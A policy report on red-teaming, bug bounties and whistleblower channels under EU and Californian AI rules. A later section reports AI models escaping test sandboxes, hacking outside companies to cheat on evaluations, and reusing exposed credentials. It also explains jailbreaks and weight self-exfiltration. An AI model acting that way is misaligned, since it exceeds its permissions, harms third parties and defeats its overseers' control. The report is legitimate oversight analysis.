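# Red-Teaming, Bug Bounties and Whistleblower Channels as Required Safety Practices for General-Purpose AI Models

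## What are red-teaming, bug bounties, flaw reporting and whistleblower channels?

Red-teaming, bug bounties, flaw reporting and whistleblower channels are ways to find problems with an AI model, or with the company that builds it, before they cause serious harm. In red-teaming, a developer authorises people to attack its defences or its model. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Flaw reporting is the wider practice of telling a developer about a flaw, with or without payment. A whistleblower channel lets staff report wrongdoing or danger they have learned of through their work, usually with a promise that their employer will not punish them.

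All four practices are older than today's AI, but rules for the most capable models have only recently begun to include them. The European Union's Code of Practice, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 each call for some of them, though these measures are not equally binding.

### The models, and who knows what about them

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on the most capable of these, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Nobody can measure these properties directly, so the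 Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code gives the makers of such models a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting, requires every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people in power. The chairs drafted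 the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

The company that trains a model holds most of what is needed to judge these dangers. It has the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data and the results of its own tests. It often has a version with few or no safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. It can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, which developers may hide from users. Regulators and outside scientists have much the same access as customers unless the developer grants them more.

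Written reports only partly close this gap. A signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report on each model before release. But the signatory writes the report itself and decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. The public sees even less, because signatories need to publish summaries only under limited conditions, as CSET points out. The AI Office also had few staff to check the reports when the Code came out. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they complained in the statement published by the Future of Life Institute that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

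There is also much the developer itself does not know. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own products, especially when customers use them in settings nobody anticipated during development. A regulator with every company document would therefore still miss things. This is why rule-makers rely on people as well as documents. Testers and outside researchers can find problems the developer has missed, and staff can disclose problems it has kept to itself.

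### Red-teaming: attacking the company, attacking the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work, and after the attacks of September 2001 the exercises expanded beyond networks to include buildings and the people who work in them.

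Security red-teaming at an AI developer belongs to this tradition. With the company's permission, testers try to break into its network, enter restricted rooms or trick an employee into giving up a password, and then report how far they got. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes this from an ordinary penetration test, in which experts search a computer system for weaknesses, because red-teaming starts from a particular adversary and that adversary's goals. Google's red team, for example, has tried to copy or steal the company's models, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*.

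This kind of test should prevent the theft of model weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and train away its refusals, and the developer's later fixes will not reach the stolen copy.

In model red-teaming, testers work on the model rather than the company's network. They try, usually by typing to the model, to make it behave dangerously or to get past its safeguards, which include training it to refuse certain requests and filtering what users send and what the model returns. An input that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. This testing can expose safeguards that work in the developer's own trials but fail when someone deliberately tries to get past them. OpenAI had expert red teams test GPT-4 in this way. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up for a much larger exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where they could test eight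 language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. According to CSET, the tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a made-up credit card number.

A company can pass one test and fail the other. One with excellent security may still sell a model that a patient user can talk into helping with a weapon. And if someone steals the weights of a model that resists every known jailbreak, they can remove that resistance. So it matters which test a company has run, but the word "red-teaming" can refer to either. A headline that a company has "red-teamed" its new model usually means that people prompted the model.

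The Code of Practice uses "red-teaming" in both senses. Its provisions on evaluating models list red-teaming as one example of a method, alongside benchmarks and simulations. In its security appendix, the word means testing who can get into the networks and premises. The appendix, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". CSET warned in 2023 that a legal duty to red-team without a shared definition leaves each company to decide what it has to do.

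Some teams do both kinds of work at once. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by January 2025, imitates real attacks on the whole product, including the software around the model, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work on a system from its proposal to its retirement, to include policy experts and ethicists as well as engineers, and to be free to ask whether AI is the right answer to the problem at all. They object that companies now test only what they have already built. This is a fair objection, since design decisions can be expensive to reverse. But a broader definition of red-teaming makes it harder for a regulator to say that a company has not done it. Even the narrow definition is unsettled. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* reports that workshop participants agreed that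 red-teaming involves playing the adversary, but acknowledged that there were no best practices for doing so and left open what it means to "break" a model.

### Bug bounties and flaw reporting

A red team looks for flaws where the developer asks it to, while bug bounties and open reporting channels bring in people the developer did not choose, who have ideas it had not thought of.

Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered rewards for bugs in the mid-1990s. Its $500 prize remained roughly the going rate until 2010, when Google set a top reward of $1,337 and a bidding contest with Mozilla began, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*. According to Plantin and Hurel (2025) in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, the practice became respectable when the US Department of Defense invited hackers to "Hack the Pentagon" in 2016.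 By then much of the business ran through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect companies with independent researchers and handle the payments.

A company that opens a bounty first publishes its scope (the systems and types of flaw it will pay for) and a scale of rewards. A researcher who finds a flaw writes it up so that others can reproduce it. Staff at the company or the platform then separate the real findings from the noise, and programme managers told Plantin and Hurel that there is a lot of noise. Someone inside the company has to be persuaded to fix the flaw, and the researcher and the company negotiate when to make it public.

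AI developers run two kinds of bug bounty, which differ in scope. A security bounty covers software flaws, such as a hole in a website that exposes other customers' conversations. OpenAI's security bounty, run through Bugcrowd, focuses on flaws in ChatGPT and in the interfaces that programmers use. A safety bounty covers the model's behaviour and misuse, so a working jailbreak can earn a reward. Anthropic announced one in 2024, run through HackerOne and open only to invited researchers. Longpre and colleagues describe both kinds and note that many AI programmes exclude misuse and harmful content.

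Both kinds are called "bug bounties", so the difference is easy to miss from outside, but it is large in practice. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws at all. Where policies did address them, breaches of ordinary security goals were in scope 91% of the time and jailbreaks 27%. The sample extends well beyond frontier developers to makers of apps and data tools, and the companies that spelled out their position on AI flaws were typically model suppliers, so the figures describe the industry better than they describe its leaders. Still, a company's bug bounty is weak evidence that it would pay anyone for showing that its safeguards fail. The Code of Practice provides for both kinds. Under security, it lists competitive bounties for systems that face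 the public internet, and it lists bounties again among the ways of monitoring a model after release.

Many companies accept flaw reports without paying for them. This practice also began with software, where researchers and companies spent about three decades developing a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw to the company privately and may publish it after an agreed period for repairs. If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can inform them, a role that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University did much to establish. The delay protects users while the flaw remains unfixed, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to fix it. Researchers also look for a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within its rules.

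This routine fits AI imperfectly. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it is intended or has caused harm. This definition has to be much broader than that of a software vulnerability, because a model can give dangerous advice without any error in its code. Its breadth also makes flaws harder to judge. A model may give a bad answer on one attempt and a good one on the next, and the company may change the model without users noticing. A single jailbreak can work on several companies' models, but companies that receive reports do not pass them on by default. An ordinary example of flaw reporting is OpenAI's web form, where any user can report content that seems to break the company's policies.

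Bounties and reports should therefore catch flaws that the developer never looked for. The developer steers the search more with a bounty, because researchers look for the flaws that its scope rewards. This helps when the developer knows roughly where its weaknesses are. An unpaid channel with a broad remit can take in problems that no one would have thought to include in a bounty's scope.

### Whistleblower channels

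These practices don't help much when the developer already knows about a danger and keeps quiet. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work, either to someone senior in the organisation, to an authority or to the public. At an AI developer, an engineer might learn that managers released a model after it failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, and take the results to a regulator. An outside tester could perhaps discover that the model is dangerous, but only someone inside is likely to know that the company had seen the results and released it anyway.

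Laws that protect whistleblowers developed largely in response to financial wrongdoing and threats to physical safety. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders and requires those companies to give staff a confidential way to raise concerns about the accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose information leads to large penalties. American nuclear workers who raised safety concerns gained protection in the 1970s. Britain passed its Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998 after a series of scandals and disasters, including the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, in which staff had seen the danger but either kept silent or were ignored. The EU's 2019 directive covers financial services as well as product and transport safety.

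A company can have a whistleblower channel without protecting the people who use it, or protection without a channel. A hotline is of little use to employees who expect to be fired for calling it, and a ban on retaliation does little for those who don't know whom to tell. The Code of Practice's signs of what it calls a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff actually use, a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

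The older model of whistleblower protection suits someone who reports accounting fraud, who can usually name the law that the company has broken. It suits AI less well, because an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may be reporting a judgement about probabilities, at a company that has broken no law and before anyone has been harmed. A statute that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not protect that engineer. In the Code's wording, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the test is instead whether the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the information about the risk is true.

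## Which rules require these practices, and who enforces them?

In Europe, the AI Act is binding and the Code of Practice is voluntary, so how firmly a practice is required depends on which of them it appears in. The Act itself covers the red-teaming of models, while bug bounties appear only in the Code. A developer can disregard the Code's wording on whistleblowers without breaking the law. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, and they are stricter about protecting staff than about testing.

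### How much of this is European law

Model red-teaming has the firmest legal basis. Article 55 of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The article does not mention security red-teaming, so a company could in principle meet the cybersecurity duty without hiring anyone to attempt a break-in, but it would struggle to show that its defences were adequate if nobody had attacked them.

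The law also protects staff who report breaches of the Act. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to these reports, so a developer that employs people in an EU country owes them this protection whether or not it has signed the Code. The Code's own provisions are weaker. Its items on reporting channels and retaliation are among seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could lack one of them and still argue that its culture is healthy. The experts who chaired the drafting thought the existing law left gaps, and in the statement that the Future of Life Institute published, they asked the AI Office to open its own channel for AI whistleblowers. The Office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a commentary by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents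 model developers.

Only the Code, not the Act, provides for bug bounties and secure channels through which outsiders can report flaws. The Code calls for security red-teaming, security bounties and independent security reviews only "as appropriate", and for the independent reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate. It attaches no such condition to the secure reporting channel, so a signatory has a firmer duty to accept reports of security problems than to pay for them.

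The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", as used in "as appropriate", as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company that skips red-teaming because it is expensive or embarrassing does not meet the definition. But the company first decides what is necessary, and the AI Office can only dispute that decision afterwards. The Code also does not define "frequent", so one signatory could test its defences monthly and another yearly, and both could claim to comply.

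The Code's provisions on monitoring a model after release are looser still. They list bug bounties as one of eleven example methods, along with user feedback and public leaderboards. A signatory must take the examples into account but need not adopt any particular one.

### Substitutes, exemptions and companies that have not signed

Measure 6.2 of the Code lets a signatory replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of how the company is organised or how its computer systems work. A security bounty is meant to check the integrity of network software, which a company could plausibly do by paying specialists to review its code all year round. Security red-teaming would be harder to replace, because it is meant to check the controls on network and physical access and find the gaps, and few other exercises show whether an outsider can get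 past both.

A signatory that uses a substitute for a listed measure must justify it in the report it sends the AI Office before release. This flexibility is sensible, since attackers change their methods faster than anyone can redraft a code. But it makes the AI Office's work harder, because officials must judge whether the substitute works as well as the listed measure, which takes knowledge of computer security.

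Under a broader exception, none of the Code's security commitment applies to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The commitment does not specify how to make the comparison. Elsewhere the Code requires benchmark scores before a company may treat one model as no more dangerous than another, but here it uses only the word "inferior". A model could be weaker than a downloadable rival at most tasks but better at finding flaws in software. The exception also widens as downloadable models improve, so a company may be able to drop its protections for an older model while still selling it. The exception does not affect model red-teaming, monitoring after release or the provisions on staff, which fall under other commitments.

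A developer can also decline to sign the Code. The European Commission explains that the Act allows such a company to show compliance by other adequate means, and that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed only that the Code is an adequate tool. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission told non-signatories that it expected them to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and that they might receive more requests for information.

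Most of the best-known Western developers signed the Code. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta and the Chinese companies must still comply with Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have made no promise about bounties.

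Much of the Code was familiar to the companies that signed it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, rather than its final text, with the public safety frameworks, model documentation and similar papers of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This counts against the complaint that the drafters invented burdens nobody had taken on before. The study did not set out to judge compliance, and it doesn't show that the companies did what their documents described.

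### What the American rules require

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

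*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The statute does not mention red-teaming or bug bounties, but the framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the protection of unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders.

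SB 53 therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If a developer writes that it will red-team its offices twice a year and doesn't, California's attorney general can sue. A promise only to "consider" such exercises is much harder to enforce, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to keep the promises general. The law only partly offsets this incentive by requiring companies to publish their frameworks, where critics can compare them, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

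The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

SB 53 protects staff more firmly than the Code does. It forbids retaliation against covered employees, meaning those whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

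| Practice | EU law (binding) | Code of Practice (voluntary) | California's SB 53 (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Adversarial testing of the model; adequate cybersecurity, with no mention of security red-teaming | Model red-teaming as an example of an evaluation method; security red-teaming "as appropriate" | No duty to red-team; the developer's framework must describe third-party assessment and the protection of weights |
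| Bug bounties | No duty | Security bounties "as appropriate"; bounties as an example of monitoring after release | No duty |
| Flaw and incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents to the authorities | Secure channel for outsiders to report security problems; deadlines for reporting incidents | A means for the public to contact the developer; a state channel for critical safety incidents |
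| Whistleblower channels | Protection for people who report breaches of the Act | Active channels and no retaliation, as signs of a healthy risk culture | No retaliation against covered employees; an anonymous channel at large developers |

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is stricter on some points. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and penalties for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

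Ziosi and her co-authors describe the thinking behind SB 53 as "trust but verify". Because the companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. Lawmakers learn what works before deciding on more detailed rules. This approach makes sense while nobody knows which safeguards are best, but it depends on the checking, and the Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment but sets no minimum for assessors' access or independence.

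The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses outside checking more directly. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. This order is odd because the companies will have chosen their auditors before the standards for judging those controls are settled. Neither deadline covers bug bounties or whistleblower channels, and a company could meet both without letting anyone attack its systems. An auditor might ask to see red-teaming results, but reviewing them would not involve running the tests.

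Federal law could still displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California can also let developers follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of SB 53's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. In November 2026 Ziosi and her colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and they hoped the law's results would inform federal policy.

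### The AI Office starts asking questions

The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order specific changes and, ultimately, take a model off the market.

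The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought understated their importance. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and buildings so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain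 under human direction'*).

Virkkunen did not mention bug bounties or whistleblower channels in the interview. This is consistent with the Act, which requires security and evaluation but not bounties. The Office can ask whether a signatory runs a bounty, as evidence of how the company monitors its models, but it can't fine a company merely for not having one.

Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months. Companies are legally required to answer a request. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company.

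### Escaped agents and the limits of the Act

A harder case arose before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

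Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked in a further request how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

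The Commission may open formal proceedings next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers have argued that the research exemption covers testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's live systems has reached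 the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company intended its model to leave the test environment.

The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, according to Bloomberg's sources, it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then be examining how the company manages its risks, which is a continuing duty, rather than the test itself. Second, Stan describes one of the models in the OpenAI incident as the company's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the exemption for work before release would be harder to invoke.

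The Code is clearer about work inside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and it asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Its list of insider threats includes models that copy their own weights out of the company, and it calls for sandboxes, sealed environments for running a model, to reduce that risk. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notification suggests that the law is relevant to the incident, though under the Code such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code is also voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act to conduct that the Act leaves out.

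California's SB 53 expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so companies could not rely so easily on a model still being in the laboratory. But a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services might therefore never hear about a break-in that hurt nobody. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their concern seems justified, because such a break-in could be an early sign of something worse.

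The EU is also short of staff. Stan put the unit with the new powers at 36 people, while the Code's chairs had asked for 100. The chairs had also wanted 200 people working on the Act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but recruits from the leading developers by hiring much faster and paying well above usual government salaries. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. When the Code came out, *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argued that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The Hugging Face case will test both, because the Commission has to understand what happened inside two well-defended companies and then defend a contested reading of the Act against their lawyers.

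### What would count as evidence

In a November 2026 open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market.

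The Code already requires signatories to give the Office evidence of their model red-teaming. A signatory's report must contain all the results that matter for understanding a systemic risk, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for many more, and a large sample would make it hard for a company to pass off a superficial test as a demanding one. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave its testers, or arrange for outside evaluators to give the Office this information directly. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain why it met the conditions for going without one.

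Signatories have to report less about security red-teaming. They must describe their security measures, explain how these meet their security goal and attach available reports from independent security reviews, but they have no equivalent duty to hand over their own red team's findings. Even if its red team reached the model weights, a signatory might report to the AI Office only that it carries out frequent red-teaming. The Office can request records of the signatory's processes and key decisions, but the report may give it no reason to do so.

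The most useful records would show what the company did about the weaknesses that testing found. A company can easily produce a red-teaming policy, a contract with a security firm and a certificate of completion, even if nobody acted on the findings. A dated list of weaknesses, each with a repair and a second attack that failed, would be much harder to fake. For a bug bounty, the equivalent records are the valid reports and the time the company took to fix each problem. The number of reports is not enough, because a low number can mean that the software is sound or that researchers have stopped taking part.

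Whistleblower channels are difficult to judge from outside, since an unused channel may mean that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to raise them. The Code suggests anonymous surveys asking whether employees know about the channels and feel comfortable using them, which would help distinguish the two. SB 53 instead requires large developers to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and normally to share reports and responses with their directors and officers every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised annual figures on the employee reports that the office has reviewed. Those figures could show whether employees report concerns to the state, but not what happens to concerns that stay inside a company.

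The Code also requires signatories to review at least once a year how well they have followed their own safety framework, and to record any lapses and the reasons for them. A review that records lapses may be more informative than a clean one, because it is unlikely that everyone in a company that develops models quickly has followed every procedure.

Outside assessors can test these accounts, but the public may not see the evidence that persuaded them. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data that Anthropic provided, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.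 An outsider could hardly have made this useful correction from public documents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That reason may well be sound, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But withholding information also means that readers must trust METR's account of how strong its evidence is, and that the company under assessment decided what they could see. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact the documents it requires to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

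Under the Code, the AI Office receives a signatory's report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. Outside evaluators control the publication of their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. A developer can therefore satisfy the rule on independent testing and still negotiate a contract that keeps the most embarrassing results from the public. The AI Office could then ask the company for the missing evidence, if it has staff available to review it.

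## How does a developer test its own defences against theft?

A developer must decide whom its defences should stop before it can test them. Under the Code of Practice, each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its security measures should withstand, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

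The Code's glossary, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, sets a benchmark for outside attackers without state backing. Their operation is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A signatory may plan for stronger attackers but not for weaker ones. The Code gives no such figures for state intelligence services, which a company must consider only if it expects them to attack. A company that owns one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to justify not expecting such an attack.

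The benchmark closely follows *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. They catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, for which the study uses nearly the same figures as the Code: ten people, several months and $1 million. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, which the study compares to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. The Code mentions the study as guidance that signatories can compare their defences with but does not adopt its levels, so a company could meet the benchmark without being able to stop a foreign intelligence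 service from stealing its weights.

### The checks in Appendix 4.5

Appendix 4.5 of the Code lists the checks that should show whether a company's defences meet its Security Goal. The first is an independent security review, in which outside specialists examine how the company has designed and configured its defences and judge whether these would stop the attackers it has named. The reviewers must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code calls for such reviews only where in-house expertise falls short, so the company has to judge whether its own expertise is sufficient.

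Red-teaming tests the controls on access to networks and buildings. A reviewer may confirm that a data centre admits only people on a list, while a red team tries to get in without being on it. Testing networks and buildings together makes sense because an intruder who talks their way past reception may find an unlocked computer. This item does not require outside testers, so a company can use its own staff. Employees know the systems well but may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built them. Bug bounties cover the software that faces the public internet.

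Periodic personnel integrity testing is meant to check that the defences against insiders work. The Code does not define it, but police forces use the term "integrity test" for a staged opportunity to misbehave. At an AI developer, a tester might pose as a recruiter for a rival and offer an engineer money for access to the weights, to see whether the engineer accepts, refuses or reports the offer. Such tests need care, because employees who suspect a trap may stop raising real concerns.

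A staged bribe can test only some of the insider defences, which include not only background checks and training in how to recognise an insider threat but also sandboxes for models and checks for tampering with training data. The only test the Code lists for insider defences is of personnel, so a company that follows the list literally could leave its sandboxes untested, which would be a serious omission. Besides the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, models from Google and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, and in most of the cases the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

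The appendix also calls for software that monitors every network and device for signs of an intruder, and for a security team that responds to the alerts. The company still has to test whether these defences work, which a red team can do if nobody warns the security team about the attack. Detection is especially useful against the theft of weights, because the files are so large that a thief needs time to copy them out.

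### One exercise from scoping to retest

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six months and wants to know whether the benchmark attacker could steal it. The developer places a decoy file in the system that holds the real weights and gives it the same protection. The red team then tries to get the decoy out of the company. If it succeeds, it has shown that the real weights could be stolen without having to handle them.

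A few senior people then agree which offices, networks and suppliers the testers may attack, what they must not touch and who can stop the exercise in an emergency. A regulator could ask for this scope, the names of the people who approved it and the reasons for any exclusions. The exclusions may be the most revealing part, because if the scope leaves out the computers that train the model, a failed attack is little evidence of whether a thief could steal the weights from there.

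The contract with the testers should show how their effort compares with the benchmark. Ten people working for three months do about 130 person-weeks of work, while two testers hired for a fortnight do four. A company can partly make up for this difference by giving the testers a starting position inside the network, such as an ordinary employee's laptop, so that they don't spend most of their time trying to break in. Security specialists call this assumed compromise. A regulator could ask for the contract, the testers' qualifications and a record of their access.

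During the attack, the testers keep a timed log of their actions, and the security team's systems record alerts and responses. Comparing the two records shows when the defenders first had a chance to notice the intrusion, when they did notice it, and how far the testers had got by then. A regulator should ask for both records, because the testers' report alone may not show that an alert went off and nobody read it.

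The testers and defenders then review the attack together, a practice known as purple teaming because it combines the red team with the defending "blue" team. They list each weakness, and managers decide who will repair it and by when. Managers may also leave a weakness unrepaired, perhaps because the repair would delay research. These decisions matter as much as the technical findings, and a regulator could ask who made them and why.

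Finally, the testers retry the routes that worked, along with close variations, and record the results. If they still reach the decoy, the company has to reconsider the release, because the Code allows signatories to proceed only if the systemic risks, including those from theft, are acceptable.

The AI Office should be able to request most of these records under the Code. However, the Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safety mitigations for ten years after release, but sets no such period for records of security testing. A company may have deleted an attack log by the time an official asks for it two years later.

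### How European banks do it

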